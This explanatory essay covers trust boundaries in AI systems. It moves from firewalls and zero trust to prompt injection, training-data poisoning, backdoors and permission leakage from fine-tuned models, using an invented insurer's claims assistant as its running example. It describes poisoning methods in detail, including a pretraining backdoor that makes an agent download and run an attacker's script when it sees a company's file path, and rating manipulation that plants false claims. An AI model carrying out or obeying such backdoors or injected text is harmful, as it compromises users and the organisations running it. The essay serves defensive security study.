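# Trust boundaries in AI systems, from training data to agents

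## Trust boundaries and what firewalls and logins check

A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system that its operators trust to different degrees. A familiar example is the point where a company's own network meets the public internet. Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a page of guidance for software designers, adds connections to third-party services and parts of a system that only administrators can use, and notes that attackers target trust boundaries more than any other places. The term is newer than the practice, and a search of old textbooks described on the Shostack + Friends Blog found no mention of it in the 2002 edition of *Writing Secure Code* but a proper definition in the 2003 edition.

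AI systems have the same trust boundaries as other software, and several of their own. Developers train language models on text written by strangers. Companies pass finished models to one another as files. Models in use read emails and web pages from outside, and increasingly act after reading them. Companies already guard boundaries, chiefly with firewalls, logins and access checks. Whether these controls are enough for AI systems depends on what they check, which is easiest to see in a system without AI.

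### Principals, logins and access checks

A hypothetical insurer lets customers file claims and follow their progress on a website. A web server receives each request, an application produces the reply, and a database stores the claims. Anyone on the internet can send anything to the web server, so there is a trust boundary in front of it. There is another in front of the database, which accepts queries only from the application.

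A *principal* is a person, program or organisation that can hold permissions and be held accountable for requests. Examples include a customer with an account and the program that sends each night's payments to the bank. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, calls the principal the unit of accountability. It also points out that one person can be two principals. For example, a claims handler who insures her own car with the company she works for has a staff account and a customer account, and her staff permissions should not apply when she logs in as a customer.

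*Authentication* is checking who or what is making a request. On the website, this happens when a customer types her password and the code from her phone. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it narrowly as proof that the person logging in possesses and controls something the system has tied to the account, such as a password or a device. A successful login therefore shows that whoever logged in has the customer's password and phone, but not what they will ask for next.

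*Authorization* is deciding whether that principal may perform a given action on a given resource. The customer may read claim 4471, which is hers. If she changes the number in the address bar to 4472, the application has to refuse, even though her login is genuine. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this kind of check on every access to every object. They saw that it would need a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, so the check can be no more reliable than the authentication it depends on.

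They pictured a wall around each object, with a door and a guard. The guard can work from a list of people he may let in, or he can accept a ticket from whoever presents one. Tickets are quicker to check, but the guard doesn't know how the bearer got the ticket, and it may be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. A website that keeps a customer logged in by storing a secret value in her browser is using tickets.

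*Segmentation* means dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed traffic between them. The insurer, for example, lets its application connect to the database but blocks connections from the guest wi-fi in the lobby. A firewall enforces the list. Firewalls mainly check where traffic comes from and where it is going, though many can also scan it for known attacks.

A firewall rule determines whether traffic may go from A to B, a login establishes who is making a request, and an access check determines whether they may perform a given action on a given object.

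### From the perimeter to zero trust

For years most organisations concentrated these checks at the outer edge of the network. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare the result to a medieval castle with thick walls and a single guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can go anywhere inside. They grant that this works well enough while all employees work in company buildings. Laptops, phones and cloud services made it less effective. An intruder who got in through one weak machine could also move to all the others, which security people call lateral movement.

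The Jericho Forum, an industry group that took up the problem in 2004, campaigned for what it called de-perimeterisation. The May 2007 version of its "commandments" kept the boundary firewall as basic protection but required individual systems and data to be capable of protecting themselves. A stronger commandment was that security attributes of the data itself should control access to it. In October 2013 the group declared its job done, and Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that it would close on 1 November.

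Fourteen months later, virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce a perimeter, according to Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google, where both worked, was partway through moving away from one. According to the same paper, Google had begun rethinking its internal security when the intrusion known as Operation Aurora occurred in 2009.

The scheme that Ward and Beyer describe has no privileged internal network, so an engineer who opens the company's code review tool goes through the same checks at her desk as in a coffee shop. Her laptop presents a certificate that identifies it. She logs in with a password and a second factor and receives a short-lived token. On every request, software in front of the tool then confirms that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company-managed device in good standing, and that she and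 the laptop each have a high enough trust level. A laptop that has missed recent security updates may drop a level.

John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, named this approach *zero trust*. In a zero trust design, the system checks every request separately and doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. The standard American reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST. *Zero Trust Architecture* compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then wait in a boarding area where everybody counts as trusted. Zero trust aims to make the boarding area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource. An earlier login also doesn't make later requests valid. On the insurer's website, a claims handler at head office would go through the same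 check as a colleague in a hotel each time either of them opened a claim.

Official guidance has since turned against relying on a perimeter. A White House memorandum of January 2022 requires US civilian agencies to adopt zero trust, and *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, calls perimeter-focused architecture "no longer effective". CISA wants much smaller network zones, with rules that consider the circumstances of a connection as well as its address. NIST and 24 collaborators have built 19 example systems from commercial products. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of perimeter and zero trust. Even so, a claim that AI defeats conventional security should be tested against properly implemented zero trust rather than the perimeter model that the guidance abandoned years ago.

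### Four assumptions behind the checks

Zero trust changed how often the checks run and how much they take into account. It did not do much about four assumptions concerning what it means when a request passes them:

- Commands are separate from data.
- An authenticated caller's requests express that caller's intent.
- Data stays under the permissions of the store that holds it.
- A program does only what its code specifies.

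Security engineers knew that none of these assumptions was ever completely true, but for each one, ordinary software had a workable fix or at least a known limit.

Software needs to keep commands separate from data. Websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If the insurer's programmers paste whatever a customer types in the surname box straight into an SQL command, a customer can type a piece of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it. This attack, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly 30 years. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the surname separately, in a parameterised query, so that the database cannot interpret the surname as a command, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that websites now rarely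 have this flaw. It argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because a model has only one stream of text to continue. A model can therefore treat text from an outside source as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

Problems of intent are harder to fix because no system can observe intent. NIST's glossary illustrates cross-site request forgery with a customer who is logged in to her bank in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email in another. If the bank's site is vulnerable, the click can send it an order for a large transfer. The order comes from the customer's own browser, within her own session, for her own account. The bank has identified her correctly and she is allowed to move the money, but she never meant to. The same glossary describes ways of confirming intent, such as making a person press a button, but the button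 confirms that she means to log in, not that she means to make this transfer. Zero trust helps somewhat, since Rose and colleagues would have the system watch for unusual behaviour and demand a fresh login when it sees any, but a small, plausible transfer would not look unusual. A related failure, the confused deputy, occurs when a program uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

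The assumption about permissions fails whenever somebody makes a copy. If a claims handler who is allowed to open a file exports it to a spreadsheet and emails it to a colleague, the database's access list doesn't apply to the spreadsheet. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing control "putting strings on information". Their example is a taxpayer who gives his income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few computer systems attempted this, and those that did managed it only partially. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the secrecy level of everything that went into a new file and gave the file the highest of those levels. This is safe, but it makes a long report secret even if only one paragraph in it is.

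Saltzer and Schroeder worried about borrowed programs, such as a fast sorting routine bought from a contractor. The routine has to read the data to be useful, and unless somebody has audited all of its code, the buyer cannot be sure that it does not keep a copy. The proposed answer was confinement, which means letting the program read what it needs and blocking every way for it to pass anything on. They thought complete confinement very difficult and perhaps impossible, because a program can signal to the outside by means as indirect as varying how heavily it uses the machine's memory. Still, the buyer can fall back on an audit, because a sufficiently patient auditor can read the code and work out what it will do.

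### Language models and the insurer's assistant

That last resort is mostly unavailable with a language model. The code that runs a model is ordinary and fairly short, but how the model responds to a given text depends on its *weights*, often many billions of numbers, which nobody can read as an auditor reads code. *Training* sets the weights. The training software has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt to make the right continuation more likely. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller collection of text to fit a model to a particular job. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

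A model's *context window* is everything it reads before producing its next output. This usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, software first searches a document store and adds the results to the context window, so that the model can answer from documents that were not in its training data. An *agent* is a model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The model still only produces text, but some of that text is a *tool call*, a request that the surrounding software run a function, such as sending an email to a certain address. The software runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Any permissions the email function has belong to the surrounding software, so a conventional access check can be applied there.

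The invented insurer, which has 2,000 staff, builds an assistant for its claims department in a series of reasonable steps. It downloads the weights of another organisation's published model and fine-tunes them on old claim files. It runs the fine-tuned model on shared hardware that handles many users' requests at once. Staff like the assistant but complain that it has no information about current claims and policies, so the company lets it search 500,000 documents. Claims handlers now spend much of their day copying the assistant's drafts into emails and its figures into the payment system, so the company gives it tools to send the emails and approve small payments.

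Suppose the insurer has put zero trust into practice. A handler logs in from a managed laptop and tells the assistant to deal with a claim for a cracked windscreen. The network rules allow the assistant's server to reach the document store. The login is genuine, and the handler has the right to open this claim and approve a payment of this size. The assistant's search returns the claim file, which includes a letter from the claimant. Rose and colleagues state that their principles cover work within an organisation and with its partners, and that a company cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. The claimant is a member of the public, and the letter is now in the context window with the handler's request and the insurer's instructions.

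## Training data: outside text that changes the model

The claimant's letter affects one conversation, because inference does not change the weights. Text in the training data does change them slightly, and everyone who uses the model then gets answers from the changed weights. *Data poisoning* means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The insurer is exposed to it indirectly, because it downloaded a model that another organisation had trained on text from the public web.

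### From a web page to the weights

Suppose somebody comments under a blog post about family cars that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. A crawler, which is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches the page over a secure connection. The crawler can verify that it reached the server for that address and that nobody altered the page on the way, but not who wrote the comment. The blog's owner may never have read it.

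Software then extracts the plain text, and filters remove pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or are badly written. The dataset's publisher releases what remains as a file. A developer logs in, downloads the file and compares its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents, with the one the publisher posted. If the hashes match, the developer has exactly the file that the publisher released, including the comment.

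The developer copies the file to a private training network that outsiders cannot reach. This protects the file from tampering and the finished weights from theft, but the file already contains the comment. The training software adjusts the weights to fit the comment, just as it does for every other sentence in the file.

All of these checks worked, but they concern where a file came from and who can reach it, so an honest comment would have passed them too. Reading the comment might not help much either, because an opinion that is harmless from one Citroën enthusiast is an attack when a single company posts it under thousands of articles.

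Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages they replaced real comments with their own text. They then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got past the filters:

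0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of pages

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages, or about 6,300 if they chose only pages with comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, they posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for those sites' defenses against bots, and it covers only one set of filters.

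### Datasets that list addresses

To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, publishers of large image datasets often release a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images, and each developer downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the content and ownership of an address can change after the list is published. When a domain name's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60.

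Carlini and colleagues bought several lapsed domains to count how many people were still downloading the datasets. They also obtained valid security certificates for the domains, so a secure connection to one of them was genuine but led to the new owner. They served no pictures and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

Hash checks fix this particular problem. The publisher records a hash of each image when compiling the list, and the downloading software discards any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted the scheme after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, the check can discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a collection first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Even resizing an image changes its hash, so the check discards harmlessly altered images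 along with malicious ones.

A hash also can't help if the content was already bad when the publisher recorded it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can vandalise an article just before it is copied. Even if a volunteer undoes the edit minutes later, the snapshot will still contain it, and the snapshot's hash will be correct. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, without accounting for bans and limits on editing. They suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release to include editors' corrections.

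### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

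The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and some extra models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would need if the attack required that same share at every size.

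| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If poisoning depends on the number of malicious documents, an attacker needs only 250, even for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If it depended on their share of the training data, the attacker would need about 210,000, and large models would get some protection from the size of their training sets. A developer collecting that much text also has to take in more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to put the documents. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are still enough for models that far beyond 13 billion parameters.

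The share of training text that is corrupted matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. Large datasets therefore dilute this kind of attack, but this is limited reassurance because a backdoor is more useful to an attacker.

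The result of Souly and colleagues has two big limits. The gibberish their backdoor produces is a nuisance rather than a danger, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, adds in its own account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen document into the dataset, rather than the number of documents.

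In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both limits. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine software fix, and stated as fact that a certain command goes with a certain trigger. The command downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. An agent used at that company would encounter such paths in normal use, so the attacker wouldn't need to send it anything.

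The backdoor survived, and the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests with such a path. The middle-sized model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. Standard tests of ability showed no sign of a problem.

But 0.1% of this dataset was 500,000 documents, far more than 250. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments to get that many into the dataset. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a rare string of characters as the trigger, which was already much less effective. With 2,500 documents, the model produced the command on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. So no one has demonstrated a low-effort attack that reliably takes over an agent, though a 1.4% rate still matters if the agent has many users.

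Clean training does largely remove the effects of some kinds of poisoning. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over another, as in the Citroën example. At the highest dose, their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect in these experiments, but more in those of Hu and colleagues. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning includes a lot of general conversation, which can weaken a general preference, but seldom includes a backdoor's trigger.

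### Ratings and saved conversations

An attacker may be able to influence training by rating a model's answers, without publishing anything. Many developers collect ratings from users, typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and train the next version to give more answers like the highly rated ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined how an ordinary user can exploit this. Users can't write the model's answers, but they can choose the question and the rating. The attacker therefore asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to say either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false answer comes up.

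Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 such examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. In multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim about wags 5% of the time before training, and 65% of the time afterwards when the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?". The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. With 100 poisoned examples of false financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%.

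The attack was much weaker in open-ended answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of answers repeated the false claim. It worked better for insecure code, where 60% of the model's programs skipped a standard security check. Insecure code is presumably easier to induce because the model has already seen plenty of it and needs little further training to produce it. These were small open models, and commercial developers may screen ratings in ways that outsiders can't test.

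The idea is older than this experiment. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated a similar attack on systems that suggest code to programmers and learn from their feedback. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the historical example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that malicious users taught to give malicious replies to everyone else.

A login shows that the person rating an answer has an account, and an access check shows that they may rate it. Neither control treats the rating as a request to change the model for all users, although the developer later uses it as one. Saved conversations widen the circle further. If the insurer retrains its assistant on old chats that staff rated highly, it also trains on the claimants' letters in those chats. The claimants have no account on the assistant at all. (The letters also contain private details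 that the model may later repeat.)

### Microsoft's advice and Shostack's reply

In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect or mitigate it. Under the heading "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries", they told developers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and the organisation that supplies it.

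Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection and changes the figures. The company still connects to the right site, and nothing in the training process reveals the change. Marshall and colleagues therefore want security reviewers to ask how the company would know that its data was poisoned, whether it trains on anything users supply, and whether it could trace a bad record to when it entered the dataset. They also want reviewers to ask whether the company could quarantine the bad data and retrain, or go back to an earlier model.

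Adam Shostack, a specialist in *threat modelling* (working out in advance what can go wrong with a system), welcomed the document but questioned the heading. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote that the advice seemed to amount to considering where training data comes from and noticing the trust boundaries there. He couldn't see why this changed how he viewed boundaries, "rather than ensuring that I track the full set". A developer who includes training data in a diagram of how data moves through the system will find the same boundaries. Shostack would also ask the questions earlier, while the developer is still choosing sources.

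Shostack is right about the concept. A web comment crosses a trust boundary in the ordinary sense when it enters a dataset, and so does a thumbs-up. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) supplies labels for the arrows on his diagram, which distinguish being able to change something at will from being able to contribute to it or influence it. Someone who posts a comment can contribute to the dataset, and through it influence the model, but can't set the weights directly.

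Marshall and colleagues add a reason to plan for failure at this boundary. A programmer who finds the boundary between the surname box and the database can secure it with a parameterised query, but finding the boundary around training data doesn't provide a comparable check. Their questions about detection and recovery are therefore needed even when the diagram is complete.

### Filters, provenance records and retraining

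Filtering is the most obvious defence, but recent results are poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none. The best missed the majority and scored 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example and flagging nothing else. The poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers on the right subject.

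A fixed count makes filtering harder. If 250 documents are enough, an attacker who expects a filter to remove 90% of them can plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison. A stricter filter also removes more good data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter for images and text, describes an arms race in which attackers adapt their material to each new detection method. Filtering still makes attackers do more work, and crude poison is easier to remove. When Graf and colleagues used software to reword the text before training, as some developers do, the rewording removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two thirds of the planted opinions.

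*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of data came from and what has been done to it. It can't show that a text is harmless, but it lets a developer treat sources differently. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anybody can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. The proposals are sensible, but the researchers haven't tested them. The record for an anonymous comment will usually lead to a website rather than a person. Provenance is most useful when a developer has found one bad document and needs to find the others from the same source.

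Of these remedies, only retraining from a clean version removes the poison's influence completely, provided the developer can tell which version is clean. For a large model, this may mean repeating the most expensive part of training. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data is cheaper but less reliable. One of Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded slowly with this method, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor was almost unchanged after three rounds of clean training. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage overall, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

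Only someone who holds the training data can search it and retrain without the bad parts. The insurer downloaded only the finished weights, so it can't do this with the web text used to train them. But it can keep dated copies of those weights and of every set of claim files it uses for fine-tuning. If it later finds a poisoned letter in those files, it can remove the letter and repeat the fine-tuning from the original weights.

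## Fine-tuning on internal records: lost file permissions

Access lists let the claims department open the claim files that the insurer uses for fine-tuning, but keep the sales team out. The company gives the fine-tuning software permission to read the files, and the access lists don't carry over to the new weights it produces. A salesperson who can't open a claim file may still get some of its contents by asking the assistant.

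A login can block the sales team from the assistant entirely, but it can't give them access while hiding what the model learned from one file. Each training step slightly changes many weights, and later files change the same weights again, so the model has no separate part for claim 4471 that could be given its own access check. A spreadsheet exported from a database also loses the database's access list, but the company can set new permissions on the spreadsheet.

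*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that trains a model on pay policies that only the HR department may read. An employee from another department could learn the policies from the model's answers, possibly by accident, even if the model only paraphrases them. Many companies scan outgoing text for data such as card numbers, but a scanner can't identify which training document an answer came from or whether the employee may read it.

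### The intersection rule

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a strict rule. A company may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in the fine-tuning data. If Aᵢ is the set of users who may read document i, the permitted users of a model trained on n documents are

U = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

The rule assumes that the original model learned only from public text. If so, the fine-tuned model can repeat only text that its users could have read anyway.

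At the insurer, all 2,000 staff may read the general guidance, and the 400 people in claims may also read claim files. Suppose 60 of those 400 are fraud investigators, and only they may read fraud files. A model trained on all three kinds of record is safe only for those 60. Now suppose the model is trained on personnel records instead of fraud files. Only the 60 people in HR may read personnel records, and none of them works in claims. Nobody may read both claim files and personnel records, so nobody may use the model.

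| Fine-tuning data | Permitted users if the 60 are fraud investigators in claims | Permitted users if the 60 are HR staff outside claims |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Guidance and claim files | 400 | 400 |
| Guidance and the 60's own files | 60 | 60 |
| All three | 60 | 0 |

Adding a document can shrink the set of permitted users but never enlarge it. One personnel letter misfiled among the claim files can reduce 400 users to none if it still has its original access list. The rule is also hard to use where permissions are fine-grained. If handlers could open only the claims assigned to them, a model trained on two handlers' files would often have no permitted users.

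The company therefore has to choose between more users and more documents. If it names the users first, software can go through the access lists once and pick every document that all of them may read. If it has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the combination with the largest number of users multiplied by documents. With 1,000 guidance documents, 20,000 claim files and 3,000 fraud files, the scores would be:

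- guidance only: 2,000 × 1,000 = 2 million
- guidance and claim files: 400 × 21,000 = 8.4 million
- all three: 60 × 24,000 = 1.44 million

The second option scores best, though the scoring gives every document equal value. Finding the best combination is very slow in large organisations, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut that starts from the access lists already in use.

Their method went into Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data. Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning overview* promises that tuned agents respect the access lists of their training data. However, access lists change. According to Microsoft, a tuned model stays the same when somebody deletes or alters the original data, unless an administrator changes the permissions on the model. (Microsoft has since announced a temporary halt to new tuning for several kinds of agent, according to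 itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, but agents that already use tuned models will keep them.)

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

The strict rule matters more in practice when a model can reproduce more of its training data. *Memorisation* means that the weights encode a particular training text, so that the model assigns it a very high probability. *Extraction* is getting the model to output that text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the tester enters 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether the model continues with the next 50. *Membership inference* is testing whether a particular record was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. This can itself be a leak. If the training data consisted of fraud files, for example,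 just learning that a certain customer's name was in it would be damaging.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, ran an extraction experiment close to the insurer's situation. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, on emails from the energy company Enron. They placed 2,000 emails that each contained a phone number among 14,500 ordinary samples. Half of these emails appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text that came before the number, let it continue with its most probable tokens, and counted only exact matches.

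| Share of numbers recovered, by how often they appeared in the training data | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker who gets a number this way doesn't know whether it is right, but the model's confidence is a good guide. When a randomly chosen correct answer is compared with a randomly chosen incorrect one, the model gave the correct one a higher probability about 91% of the time. The attack requires the exact text before the number, which an outsider would rarely have, though a colleague with half of an email thread might. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

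Other models memorise much less. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data, and sampled ten continuations per document. The model came close to reproducing 1.6% of the documents. For a model that wasn't trained on them, the figure was 0.1%, presumably because some texts are easy to guess. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Enron ones, since a phone number is much shorter than the 256-token continuations sampled here.

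Guessing also accounts for some of the leakage reported in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital records, a task that didn't require the names in the records. When given the text before a name, the smallest Llama model completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When also given the name's first letter, it made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but these covered only 15 different names each time. A much larger model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, got fewer right after fine-tuning than before.

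The intersection rule bars anyone who may not read the whole training set from all these models alike. The rule is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and it overstates the danger when a model has learned a general skill and little about any one file. An extraction test, however, finds only the passages that testers thought to look for, and it misses paraphrases like those in the pay policy example. A low extraction rate is a fair reason to let more staff use a model trained on routine claim letters, but a poor reason if the model was trained on personnel records, because a single leaked paragraph can cause harm.

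Developers can also reduce memorisation with little effort by stopping fine-tuning sooner. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes through the data, often before the models reached their best performance. The models reproduced short phrases from the training data before they reproduced whole passages, so developers can use those phrases as a signal to stop. Changing the training objective cut memorisation by up to 40%, but neither measure guarantees that a model won't memorise a particular file.

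### Separate weights for each permission group

Instead of training on all the files in the same weights, the company can train separate weights for each access level. The simplest way is to train a whole model for each level, but Segal, Shabtai and Elovici point out that each model would then learn from only a fraction of the organisation's data and might not be very useful.

Developers can instead train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, which takes fewer computing resources and leaves the original model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide on their narrow side, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many.

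In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues train one adapter for each group of records with the same access list. When a user logs in, ordinary software looks up which groups the user may read and loads only the matching adapters. Access checks can then apply to separate adapters, as they did to separate files before fine-tuning. The intersection rule still applies to each adapter, and any adapter that everybody shares must contain only what everybody may read.

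Users who belong to several groups are harder to serve. The software can run several adapters at once and average their effects, or the company can merge the adapters beforehand or train a new one on the groups' combined records. *Permissioned LLMs* compares these methods by measuring how much accuracy falls when the software loads the wrong adapters. A large fall means that the right adapters had learned something useful that the wrong ones lack. On short factual questions, with two groups per user, a Llama model's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with averaging, 18 with merging and 59 with combined training.

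The method that works best also takes the most resources, because it can require an adapter for each combination of groups, and n groups can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Ten groups could require 1,023 adapters. The insurer would need only three in either of its two cases, and Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to stay far below the maximum. But they also report that their methods don't scale beyond a handful of groups or handle deep hierarchies, and they ran each fine-tuning only once. Telling a single model in its prompt to respect permissions would take almost no extra resources, but it was ineffective in their tests.

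Better merging would remove much of the expense. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tried averaging the directions and sizes of the adapters' changes separately, and found no consistent gain over plain averaging. Their Llama model answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly with either method, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

FlexOlmo applies the same idea to much larger pieces of a model. It is a *mixture of experts*, in which many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Each data owner trains an expert privately, alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model so that the experts will work together when they are later combined. Leaving out an expert removes all influence of its data, because no other expert was trained on that data.

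Shi and colleagues started from a public model with 7 billion parameters and added seven experts, which raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Leaving out the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected anything else. In a smaller version with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. Ordinary training on the pooled data gave a score of 46.3 with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 with twice as much computing and all of the data. Keeping the datasets apart therefore lowered the score by at most a few points.

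The finished model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, so it is considerably more expensive to run than the original. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, and the insurer's 500,000 documents, at perhaps 1,000 tokens each, would supply 1% of that. FlexOlmo suits hospitals or publishers that want to pool large collections, while adapters are more realistic for one company's departments.

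### Differential privacy

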